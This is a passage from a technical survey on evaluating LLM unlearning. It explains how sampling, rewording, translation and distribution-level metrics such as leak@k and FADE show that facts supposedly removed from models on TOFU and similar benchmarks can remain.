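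Refusal training produces the widest gap between the generated text and these metrics. After refusal training on the first two TOFU authors, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's overlap between generated and reference answers fell from 0.97 to 0.06. Exact memorization was still 0.76 and extraction strength 0.24, and general utility had hardly changed. A model trained this way replies that it doesn't know, but often continues correctly when given the start of the answer.

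*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) found a similar gap for planted test strings ("canaries") in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after NPO. The share of strings that greedy decoding recovered fell from 1.00 to 0.60, but the share of tokens ranked first under teacher forcing was still 0.96 with two of the three openings tested and 0.90 with the third. As in the four-token example earlier, one miss can make greedy decoding fail on the rest of the string, while under teacher forcing the next prediction still starts from the correct text. If misses were independent, a rate of 0.96 per token would mean that greedy decoding recovered a twelve-token string only 61% of the time. The paper does not interpret the 0.96 as an estimate of what the weights still contain, because it lacks the control strings needed to check whether the tokens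 are predictable without memorization.

### A token in second place

Exact memorization and extraction strength count an answer token as a miss whether its probability is 0.49, just behind another token at 0.51, or one in a million. An unlearning method can therefore do well on these metrics by lowering each answer token's probability to just below that of the top alternative.

Some training losses aim at roughly that point. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, propose a method called LoKU, whose loss for each token is

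1 + p(correct token) − p(strongest rival)

They consider unlearning complete when the rival overtakes the correct token. The loss still pushes the correct token down after that, in proportion to its remaining probability, so its final probability depends on how long training continues.

Di Gennaro and colleagues make dominance over rivals an explicit stopping rule. Their method, MASC, divides the correct token's probability by the sum of that probability and those of its strongest k alternatives. Training stops once this ratio is at or below a threshold ρ for a large enough share of the forget-set tokens. They prove that if m tokens in an answer meet the condition, its string probability is at most ρ^m. (The proof uses the plain ratio, without the optional scaling in their method.)

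The bound is valid, but it only limits the probability of sampling that exact text. In the ten-token example, if each answer token has a probability of 0.30 and its three strongest alternatives have 0.10 each, the ratio is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 at every position. With ρ = 0.5, all ten positions pass and the bound guarantees a string probability below 0.001, yet greedy decoding outputs the whole answer. A top-ranked token has a ratio of at least 1/(k + 1) when compared with its k strongest alternatives, so passing the test guarantees that the token is no longer top-ranked only if the threshold is below that value.

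### Repeated sampling

Deployed models usually sample their answers instead of decoding greedily, and two settings control how random the result is. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and divides the results by their sum, so low temperatures favor the most likely token. Top-p restricts the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

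With sampling, a token in second place matters. Suppose that each draw has a probability of 0.01 of producing an answer that reveals the fact. Greedy decoding may never show it, but the chance that at least one of 128 draws does is

1 − 0.99^128 = 0.72

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) were the first to build an evaluation of unlearning around this risk. They sample many answers to each question, by default 1,024, and give each a leakage score between 0 and 1. If the score is only yes or no, a standard confidence bound for proportions gives an upper limit on the chance that the next answer leaks. With no leaks in 1,024 draws, that chance is below 0.45% at 99% confidence. Even so, a model that leaked at a rate of 0.45% would have a 44% chance of leaking at least once in 128 further draws.

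They applied the bound to a public Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. The knowledge seemed to be gone under greedy decoding, but the bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. A bound can be high simply because the sample is small, but if they used their default of 1,024 draws, it exceeds 10% only after roughly eighty leaks.

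Their TOFU results are weaker evidence. They measured leakage by ROUGE-L overlap and combined the samples into one score, the mean plus twice the standard deviation. For NPO on Phi-1.5, the overlap was 0.22 with greedy decoding and averaged 0.21 with sampling, so the combined score of 0.34 is higher only because of the spread among samples. All of these values are below the 0.43 that Pang and colleagues measured for a Phi-1.5 retain model, although they used TOFU's smaller 1% task. An overlap of 0.34 is therefore no sign of remaining knowledge. RMU's greedy overlap of 0.70 and combined score of 0.81 are both above the retain model's value.

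### Leak@k

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how leakage grows with the number of attempts. Their metric is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

where S₁ to S_k are the leakage scores of k independent answers to one question. For a yes-or-no score with leak probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as in the calculation above. To reduce noise, they draw 200 answers per question and average over all possible subsets of size k. Repeating the whole procedure 25 times for one model gave a standard deviation of 0.001 for k = 1 and 0.007 for k = 128.

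They object that Scholten and colleagues' evaluation averages leakage over single answers, so it doesn't show how the risk builds up over repeated attempts, and that it measures leakage only by matching tokens. The first objection is only partly fair, because a bound on the leak probability per draw can be converted to a bound for any number of draws. The second doesn't apply to the Harry Potter test, which checked for the fact's keyword, but it is serious for the TOFU results. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that a reply giving Carmen Montenegro's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction has a ROUGE-L score of 0.8.

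For TOFU they use an entailment classifier instead, a model that judges whether one text implies another. An answer leaks if it implies the reference answer. They tested unlearning methods on TOFU's 10% task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, on MUSE's news articles with Llama-2-7B, and on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with Zephyr-7B. The TOFU results at T = 1 and top-p = 1, where sampling follows the model's own probabilities, include these:

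| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retain model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoKU | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

(BLUR-NPO is an NPO variant that gives the forgetting and retention goals different priorities. RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method.)

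Leakage rises steeply with k for every established method in the table, and the researchers conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But the retain model, which never saw the forget set, also reaches 0.622. At k = 128, GradDiff and NPO are clearly above it, which is good evidence that they still have some of the knowledge. BLUR-NPO and LoKU are below it, so by the retain-model standard this test provides no evidence that they kept any.

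A retain model can score this high because repeated sampling gives it many chances to guess. Some TOFU questions have only a few plausible answers, so 128 attempts will often include the right one. Classifier errors accumulate in the same way. If one of the 200 answers to a question is marked as a leak, rightly or wrongly, the estimate for k = 128 is 0.64. The classifier also seems to miss correct answers. The model before unlearning passed only 34% of questions under greedy decoding, while Belieni and colleagues found an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9 for a fine-tuned model of the same size and type.

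The news benchmark has an example of such guessing. One question asks for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. The most revealing of 64 answers from the retain model gives this number, which a model could easily guess by trying numbers close to 666.

LoKU's leakage is well below the retain model's for a single draw, but it increases twelvefold by k = 128, compared with less than fourfold for both NPO and the retain model. This would be expected if training moved the correct tokens out of first place but left them likely enough to be sampled. The paper did not test this explanation, and confirming it would require token probabilities.

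RULE samples answers from the model during unlearning, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and trains against them too. The unlearned model's leakage is nearly zero, and it performs slightly better on the retain set than before unlearning. Its leakage is also far below the retain model's, so it avoids true answers that an uninformed model would sometimes guess. Because RULE uses a leakage score to choose which answers to suppress, its low leakage is partly a direct result of training, much as low answer probability is for gradient ascent.

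### Averages and decoding settings

Most of this would not have shown up in average leakage. For NPO on TOFU, 19.0% of answers leaked under greedy decoding and 20.5% under sampling, a small difference because two opposite shifts nearly cancelled. With sampling, 10.7% of answers leaked among the 81% of questions that were safe under greedy decoding, while the share of leaking answers fell from 100% to 62.4% among the other 19%. Similar cancellation may also be why Scholten and colleagues found almost the same mean overlap for greedy and sampled answers.

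Top-p had a larger effect than temperature. At T = 1 and top-p = 0.2, TOFU leakage barely grew with the number of draws. This is expected because whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.2, it is the only token that can be sampled, which is the same as greedy decoding.

Leakage did grow at T = 0.2 and top-p = 1. A temperature of 0.2 raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the fifth power. A token half as likely as the top-ranked one becomes 1/32 as likely, and one a tenth as likely becomes 1/100,000 as likely. Regular leaks at this setting therefore suggest that the revealing tokens were nearly as likely as the top-ranked ones, though exact memorization would count them as forgotten because they weren't ranked first.

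This method is less informative on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. A model that picks one of four options at random gets a question right at least once in eight draws 90% of the time, so a score that rises with more draws is weak evidence of knowledge. For RMU, Reisizadeh and colleagues also found a rise when a judge model graded free-form answers sampled at T = 1 and top-p = 1, which is stronger evidence. NPO's accuracy stayed at 26% at every setting because the model had broken down and produced gibberish.

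### Why teacher-forced likelihood can miss a leak

The chance that one sampled answer reveals a fact is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that state it. The reference answer is one of these texts, so its string probability is a lower bound on that chance. If the string probability is high, sampling will often reveal the fact, but a model can still reveal it in other wordings when the string probability is low.

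A twenty-token reference answer with a score of 0.35 will almost never appear in 128 draws. But if ten thousand other wordings of the same fact each have a probability of one in a million, their combined probability is 0.01 per draw, and the chance that at least one appears in 128 draws is 0.72. Unlearning trains only against the reference wording and can make other wordings more probable.

In one such TOFU example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, the question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date. The reference answer repeats the place and date before saying that the author "is named Moshe Ben-David". At T = 0.2 and top-p = 1, the most revealing of 128 answers from the NPO model was "The full name of the author is Moshe Ben-David." Teacher forcing would score the name only after the reference answer's long opening, which the sampled answer omits.

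One-word answers keep stock wording from diluting the fact, but they don't solve this problem. If the reference answer is a bare number, teacher forcing measures the probability of that number directly after the question, but the model may be much more likely to start a sentence and give the number later. In several of the leaks from the news benchmark, the number appears in the middle of a line that reads like a news report.

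Once a sampled answer includes the start of the secret, the rest often follows. One news question is about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. In the leaking answers, the probability of "4" after the pound sign averaged 0.18, that of the following "5" was 0.64, and that of the final "0" was 0.86. These averages come from only two answers, out of 500 samples per question. The main obstacle was a single unlikely token, the "4", which repeated sampling eventually produces.

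Sampling, too, can miss facts that a model retains. If a fact appears once in ten thousand answers, 128 draws will find it about 1% of the time, while teacher forcing can measure a string probability of any size. A model trained to refuse may also give the same refusal in every draw, even though it would complete the answer if given the first few words. Sampling also takes more compute than teacher forcing, which needs 400 passes for 400 TOFU questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question, and the resulting 80,000 generations took ten minutes to produce and another thirty to score.

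Repeating a question also tests only one wording of it. Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the unlearned model several wordings with similar meaning and sample answers to each repeatedly.

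## Rewording tests: the same fact scored through other answers and languages

A model trained on TOFU could state the occupation of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father by replying "He is a civil engineer", "Her father works as a civil engineer" or "Civil engineering". The model divides its probability among these answers and every other possible text, so an evaluator who scores one of them measures only part of the probability that the model will state the fact.

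### The sum over wordings

For a question q and a fact F, the chance that one sampled answer states the fact is

P(F|q) = Σ P(a|q), over all answers a that state F

The probability that a model states a fact is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that express it, and the reference answer is only one of them. Suppose the reference answer has a probability of 0.01 and twenty rewordings have 0.03 each. The total is 0.01 + 20 × 0.03 = 0.61, so the model states the fact in about three of every five samples, but fewer than 2% of those samples use the reference wording.

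The sum only works for answers that exclude each other. "He is a civil engineer" is also the beginning of "He is a civil engineer in Taipei", so adding their probabilities would count some samples twice. Evaluators can avoid this by ending each string with the end-of-answer token. They also have to add string probabilities, because the sum of normalized scores isn't meaningful. If all 21 answers in the example have ten tokens, the reference answer has a normalized score of 0.63 and each rewording has 0.70, for a total of 14.7.

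The idea comes from research on multiple-choice tests. Holtzman, West and colleagues argued in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that a model can give a correct option a low probability because other correct strings compete with it. One of their questions is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a language model is more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't among the options. In another example, GPT-3 rates "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but rates "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

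"Surface Form Competition" proposes dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". This makes rare and common wordings easier to compare, and it improved accuracy on most of the paper's datasets. But the result can exceed 1, so it can't estimate how often a model would state a fact.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, wrote out the sum for multiple-choice options and noted that the full set of wordings is rarely known. They therefore bound the competition by the probability that falls outside the listed options. The same reasoning gives an upper limit for unlearning. If an evaluator finds answers that do not state the fact, and their string probabilities add up to W, then

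P(reference answer|q) ≤ P(F|q) ≤ 1 − W

If a model gives one fixed refusal with probability 0.95, all the wordings of the fact together have a probability of at most 0.05. If the evaluator knows only that the reference answer, which is one of those wordings, has a probability of 0.01, their total probability could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.

A reference answer can score low because the model puts more probability on rewordings of it, or because the model gives the fact little probability in any wording. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the answer options in the prompt moved much more probability onto them, but accuracy fell sharply for two of the six models tested, so competition between wordings had not been the main cause of those two models' errors. Telling the two explanations apart requires an estimate of the total probability of all correct wordings. Reisizadeh and colleagues'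 leak@1 on TOFU is one such estimate, because their classifier accepts any answer that implies the reference answer.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, published figures that show the competition on TOFU itself. They list a retain model's ten most likely answers to the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, with log-losses from three retain models that differ only in their random seed. Three of the ten answers make him a dermatologist, which is a wrong guess. Converted to string probabilities, they are:

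| Answer | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| "a respected dermatologist in Taiwan" | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| "a dermatologist" | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0006 |
| Sum | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The probability of "a dermatologist" varies about eightyfold between seeds, while the sum varies only twofold. This is a single question, but it suggests that a retain model's score on one string is a much noisier target than its total for a fact.

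### Rewording the answer or the question

An evaluator can reword the answer or the question, and Holtzman and colleagues also treat these as separate problems. For a given question, the probabilities of all the answers that state the fact add up to a total, and rewording the answer measures another part of that total. Rewording the question produces a new distribution over answers with its own total, which can be much higher or lower. For example, a model could state a fact once in a thousand samples after one question and nine times in ten after another.

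### Scoring a reworded answer

TOFU supplies one reworded version of each reference answer. The normalized probability of this version, called the paraphrased probability, is now used as a separate metric, and researchers have tested its reliability on models known to have or lack the relevant knowledge. It seems to be a fairer test than the original answer's probability because models aren't trained directly against the reworded answer.

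*Erasing Without Remembering* applied a rewording test to Llama-2-7B after TOFU's 1% task. After six unlearning methods, the reworded answers had average probabilities between 0.09 and 0.17. The paper concludes that the models can still recall them, but its table has no retain model for comparison. If these values are normalized for length, as the paper's other answer probabilities are, a score of 0.17 for a twenty-token answer means the whole string has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, too low for it to turn up in samples.

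Another of the paper's tests, which used reworded questions but apparently the original answers, is better evidence of remaining knowledge. Scores were 0.15 for the retain model, 0.29 after gradient ascent and 0.60 after training to prefer refusals. After the same two methods, reworded answers to these questions scored only 0.11 and 0.18. Across all six methods, the original answers scored between 2.6 and 4.5 times as high as the reworded ones, so testing with the original answers was more sensitive here.

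### A failure that the reworded answers understated

Cho and colleagues found a more extreme case with forget quality, the p-value that TOFU computes by comparing truth ratios from the unlearned model and the retain model. Each truth ratio includes only one true answer, the reworded one. They report the logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best possible result and lower values are worse.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU and used gradient ascent to remove the 1% forget set of 40 questions. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but it was −31.05 when they recomputed it with the original answers instead of the reworded ones. Their plots of individual answers explain the gap. The unlearned model's log-losses were similar to the retain model's on the reworded answers but close to zero on the original ones, which means that it still predicted the training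 text almost perfectly.

The generated text agreed with the original answers. When asked about the occupations of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents, the unlearned model repeated word for word the reference answer that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. Cho and colleagues also saw forget quality drop with the original answers on the 10% task.

The paper describes these figures as base-10 logarithms, but an exact test on two sets of 40 values can't produce a p-value below about 10⁻²²·⁷, so −31.05 can't be one. Natural logarithms would fit, and −5.03 would then mean p = 0.007. With either base, the test still distinguished the unlearned model from the retain model at the usual 5% threshold. Forget quality with the reworded answers therefore hadn't showed that unlearning had succeeded, though someone who looked only at the improvement from −20.73 could have thought it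 had. The paper also doesn't give a value with the original answers before unlearning, so −31.05 doesn't show how much gradient ascent had achieved.

In this case the failure looked much smaller when the paraphrase was scored instead of the original string, which is the opposite of the usual worry about scoring a single reference answer. A possible reason is that TOFU models train for several epochs on one wording of each fact. Before unlearning, a typical twenty-token answer has a string probability of about 0.83, which leaves only 0.17 for all other texts combined. A reworded answer can therefore be improbable because the model has memorized the fact in different words.

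An evaluator who has both strings should therefore score both and compare each score with the retain model's. If the unlearned model gives either string a much higher probability than the retain model does, that is good evidence that something from the forget set remains. If it does not, the unlearned model may still state the fact in another wording.

### Comparing whole distributions with FADE

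Adding more reference answers would help, but Cho and colleagues argue that no fixed list can cover all the wordings in which a fact might return. Their alternative, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), uses answers that the models generate themselves:

FADE = E over retain-model answers [ln P_retain(a|q) − ln P_unlearned(a|q)] + E over unlearned-model answers [ln P_unlearned(a|q) − ln P_retain(a|q)]

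E denotes an average over sampled answers. The evaluator samples 100 answers per question from each model, without top-p or similar restrictions, and computes each answer's string probability under both models by teacher forcing. The first average is large if the unlearned model gives low probability to answers that the retain model would produce. The second is large if the unlearned model produces answers that are unlikely under the retain model. In theory, FADE is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Since retain models with different seeds also differ, Cho and colleagues use the FADE between them as the realistic target.

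The five methods tested were gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, preference training towards refusals, and the LoKU loss, which lowers a token's probability below that of its strongest rival. None came close to the target. NPO and refusal training often leveled off far above it, and gradient ascent and GradDiff moved further from it during training. On the 10% task, the LoKU loss had almost perfect forget quality and preserved model utility, but the resulting model typically answered the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father by repeating the word "the".

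These results show that the unlearned models behave differently from the retain model, but not that they still encode the facts targeted for unlearning. An invented example with four possible answers shows the difference.

| Answer | Retain model | Model that kept the fact | Model that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineer (true) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Dermatologist | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.01 |
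| Dancer | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.01 |
| "I don't know" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| FADE from the retain model | 0 | 2.3 | 8.1 |

The refusing model states the fact no more often than the retain model, but its FADE is more than three times that of a model that states the fact half the time. Under the strict definition of unlearning, the high value is correct. Cho and colleagues point out that a model without the knowledge would be unlikely to refuse, and that an attacker could infer what the developers removed from unusual behavior on one topic. But someone who only wants a private fact to stop appearing would prefer the refusing model.

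FADE also treats every wording as a separate answer. It puts two models far apart if they name each profession equally often but phrase their sentences differently. Although FADE does not depend on a chosen reference answer, it does not add up the probability of a fact across its wordings.

The sampled answers are sometimes more informative than the score. For the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the refusal-trained model's most likely answers include "My understanding is that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer," which gives the true profession in a new sentence. The retain model's ten most likely answers don't include it, so this looks like a real leak.

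Some of the published log-likelihoods need checking. After gradient ascent, all 100 samples were the same text, which implies a probability near one and a log-loss near zero, but the table gives that text a log-loss of 100.5. The finding that these models differ greatly from a retain model doesn't depend on that number, since the retain models didn't produce strings of repeated words. FADE's main practical limit is its need for a retain model, which rules it out for most facts learned in a model's original training.

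### Rewording the question

Rewording a question can lower the score of a model that has forgotten nothing. One of the methods in *Erasing Without Remembering* leaves the weights unchanged and instructs the model to answer as if it had never known about the subject. With this instruction, the reference answers in the forget set of TOFU's 5% task had an average probability of 0.90 with the original questions and 0.64 with reworded ones. The retain model's score changed much less, from 0.15 to 0.12. A fall of this size after rewording is therefore not evidence of forgetting, and evaluators also need the model's score on the same reworded questions before unlearning.

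Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made that comparison for facts about 200 well-known people, such as Stephen King. They asked for the same kind of knowledge in four formats and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In the last format, the model must spell out the answer one character at a time. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct include these:

| Format | Before unlearning | After gradient ascent | After refusal training |
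|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.46 | 0.27 (−42%) | 0.19 (−58%) |
| Fill in the blank | 0.77 | 0.40 (−49%) | 0.51 (−34%) |
| Multiple choice | 0.71 | 0.57 (−20%) | 0.67 (−6%) |
| Spelled out | 0.42 | 0.36 (−15%) | 0.34 (−19%) |

The two methods seem to fail for different reasons. Refusal training used question-answer pairs, and its effect was weaker in formats that looked less like them. Gradient ascent used plain text, so it worked about equally well on ordinary questions and fill-in-the-blank questions. Its effect was much smaller when the answer was given as letters or option labels, which are different tokens from the words it had suppressed. Ye and colleagues conclude that such methods may only reduce the probability of particular tokens without removing the underlying knowledge.

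The percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast because guessing gives a multiple-choice score well above zero. If the questions have four options, the part of the score above chance fell by 31% after gradient ascent, compared with 20% for the full score. There is also no retain model for these people, so nobody knows what a model trained without data about them would score in each format.

On Mistral-7B, by contrast, the spelled-out answers made forgetting look more thorough than it was. NPO lowered their probability by 80%, but it also lowered the probability of spelled-out answers about other people, whose facts the model was meant to retain, by 72%. Most of the fall therefore came from damage to the model's ability to do the task.

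### Other languages and scripts

Translation can change the question, the answer or both, so it can help separate their effects. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports the largest test of this kind. Its benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script, and uses the facts in TOFU and a second dataset. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with a matching retain model, and produced 287 unlearned checkpoints. For 243 of these, the model learned and unlearned the facts in the same language.

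The score is the normalized answer probability, but Skow and colleagues place it on a scale between the retain model and the fine-tuned model:

R = (p_unlearned − p_retain) / (p_fine-tuned − p_retain)

This normalized residual is 1 if unlearning changed nothing and 0 if the score matches the retain model's. With a fine-tuned score of 0.95, a retain score of 0.35 and an unlearned score of 0.50, R is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, so a quarter of the gap remains. The formula subtracts the part of the score that comes from predictable wording. R is negative when unlearning overshoots and the score falls below the retain model's. R is unstable when the fine-tuned and retain scores are close. If they are 0.15 and 0.10, a change of 0.01 in the unlearned score moves R by 0.2.

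They stopped unlearning at the first checkpoint that had closed at least 95% of the gap in the training language. This prevents a method from appearing to remove more in other languages just because it ran longer. The removal figures below are 1 − R, as percentages.

| Method | Question and answer in the training language | Only the question translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
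| GradDiff | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 |

The first column is near 100 by design. With both translated, RMU left more than a third of the gap on average and three quarters of it in the worst language. GradDiff's 110.5 means that it pushed the average translated answer below the retain model's level. But only 71% of the other languages reached 90% removal and the worst one still had 26% of its gap, so the average combines overshooting in some languages with remaining knowledge in others.

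A smaller experiment changed only the script of the question. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet and answers in the usual Devanagari script. For a question about Kalkidan Abera's genre, unlearning lowered the reference answer's score from 0.538 to below 0.001 after the Latin-script question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 after the same question in Devanagari. The answer string was identical in both tests, so an evaluator who used only the Latin-script question would have missed the knowledge that remained in the model, even with a perfect list of answer wordings.

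Sixteen experiments, covering two model families, two methods, both scripts and 318 facts, together showed the same pattern. Unlearning raised the answer's log-loss more when the test question used the same script as the unlearning questions than when it used the other script. The difference was 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU. If these are means per token, the normalized score fell about 420 times further with the matching script for SimNPO and 3,900 times further for RMU.

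Smaller changes within English also affect the score, though less. After unlearning, the name of an author born in Baku scored 0.827 when the prompt began "Tell me" and 0.621 after a question that gave the date before the place. Questions with a changed modal verb left the answer most accessible in all three model families. They gave a higher score than other rewordings in 68% of comparisons after SimNPO, down from 78% before unlearning, so their advantage already existed and became smaller.

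Generated answers support the finding that forgetting transfers poorly between languages. Skow and colleagues applied unlearning in English only to a separate set of nine models, each of which had learned the facts in six languages. A judge model rated 55% of the generated answers as still giving the fact in full. Unlearning in all six languages reduced this to 14%, but the share of gibberish rose from 3% to 17%. Skow and colleagues therefore developed a way to choose a few languages for unlearning so that the forgetting should spread to the others. This lowered the average residual in the languages not used for unlearning by 7.8 to 27.3% compared with the average over all possible choices.

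Scoring a fact in another language can also give a low score when nothing has been forgotten. Before any unlearning, learning a fact raised the answer's score by 0.82 on average when both question and answer were in the training language. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both were. An evaluator who scored only translated answers would therefore find little sign of facts that a freshly fine-tuned model readily states in its training language.

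Part of the reason is that these small models write many of the 174 languages poorly, but the gain was modest even in the best languages. With both question and answer translated, the largest average gain for any language was 0.30 for Aya (Danish), 0.27 for Qwen (Spanish) and 0.22 for Llama (English). Each translated answer is also just one possible wording in its language, so it shares probability with the others.

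A low score on a reworded or translated answer is no stronger evidence that the model doesn't know the fact than a low score on the original answer. It is informative only if the model scored clearly above the retain model on the same question and answer before unlearning. Skow and colleagues applied a similar rule when they looked for the languages in which unlearning transferred worst. They excluded any language where the fine-tuned model scored below 0.10 or less than 0.05 above the retain model.

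## Tracking where the probability goes during unlearning

When unlearning lowers the string probability of a typical TOFU reference answer from about 0.83 to almost zero, the lost probability goes to other texts. The reference answer's score doesn't show how much of it went to wrong answers, refusals, gibberish or the same fact in other words.

Much of the lost probability tends to go to outputs that were already likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They were studying direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and used the effect to explain why even the better responses become less likely when DPO runs too long. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that unlearning uses the same kind of reversed gradient as DPO.

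### Which tokens gain the most

At each position, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits, z, into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all tokens j

Gradient ascent minimizes ln p_t, where t is the reference token. The derivative of ln p_t is 1 − p_t for the reference token's own logit and −p_k for the logit of any other token k. A small step of size η therefore changes the logits by

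Δz_t = −η(1 − p_t), Δz_k = +ηp_k

Each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) makes the simpler assumption that the alternatives keep their relative probabilities. Under that assumption, if the reference token's probability falls from p_t to zero, an alternative that started at p_s rises to p_s/(1 − p_t). The gradient favors the most likely alternative more strongly than this assumption implies.

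Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and is about to answer a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The reference answer starts with "Hsiao".

| Token | Before unlearning | "Hsiao" at 0.01, ratios kept | "Hsiao" at 0.10, gradient steps | "Hsiao" at 0.01, gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hsiao" | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| "She" | 0.060 | 0.594 | 0.788 | 0.946 |
| "Her" | 0.030 | 0.297 | 0.092 | 0.036 |
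| "The" | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.020 | 0.008 |

The probability of "Her" triples at first, but most of that gain then shifts to "She". This fits *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), which describes a squeezing effect that lowers the probability of every response except the most confident one.

The example changes the logits directly, while real training changes weights that all positions and questions share. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes a similarly simple classifier and notes that several of the classifier's patterns also appear in fine-tuning real language models. The calculation is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the change, but not to its size.

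The gradient depends only on probabilities, not meaning. An answer that starts with "She" could give the true fact or a false one, so whether squeezing reveals the fact depends on which answers the model already ranked highly.

### Two low scores with different causes

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that on TOFU the likely alternatives to the reference answer are mostly rewordings of it. They ran unlearning on the 10% task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and generated answers with greedy decoding.

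One question is which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in. The reference answer is that she writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO lowered the normalized probability of this answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and the overlap between the generated and reference answers from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still replied "She mainly writes in English." If the reference answer has about twenty tokens, its string probability fell from 0.67 to below 10⁻²⁴. About two thirds of the total probability therefore moved to other texts, and the one produced by greedy decoding contained the fact.

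After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents by repeating the word "always". The reference answer's probability and overlap were both 0.00. An evaluator who prefers low scores would rank this model, which can no longer answer anything, above the NPO model.

### Following groups of answers through training

To test whether the English example was typical, Li and colleagues collected varied answers from the original model by beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step. They sorted the answers by probability into a high band (top 20%), a middle band (next 40%) and a low band (bottom 40%). They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to rate how close each answer was in meaning to the reference answer.

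Answers in the high band were the most similar to the reference. The answers the model generated after NPO were only slightly less similar than those, and were more similar than answers in the middle band and considerably more similar than a retain model's answers. The comparison with the retain model is the paper's best evidence that NPO left some of the knowledge in place, because both models get the same hints from the questions.

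The bands themselves are weaker evidence. Beam search on a model that has memorized an answer will mostly find that answer and near copies of it. The paper doesn't mention removing the reference answer from the high band, and leaving it in would make the band look more similar to that answer.

Li and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of each band during unlearning. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the high band first became more likely as the reference answer became less likely. Its probability later fell too under gradient ascent, as the model broke down, but stayed high under NPO.

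These curves move in the direction that squeezing predicts, but they don't show how much of the lost probability the high band received. If a rewording's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million, its log-probability climbs steeply, but the model still almost never produces it. Measuring the transfer would require adding up the string probabilities in each band, as with the sum over wordings, and comparing the total with the probability the reference answer lost.

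### When the second-ranked token takes over

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses KnowUnDo, a dataset of invented private details such as email addresses, to plot the five most likely tokens before and after unlearning.

The original Llama-2-7B model had several fairly likely candidates. After NPO, the second most likely token became the most likely, as "She" does in the four-token example. Gradient ascent went further and left the probability on seemingly random tokens. Xu and colleagues describe this as a two-stage "probability seesaw", in which training first suppresses the top token, which raises the probability of other likely tokens, and then suppresses those too.

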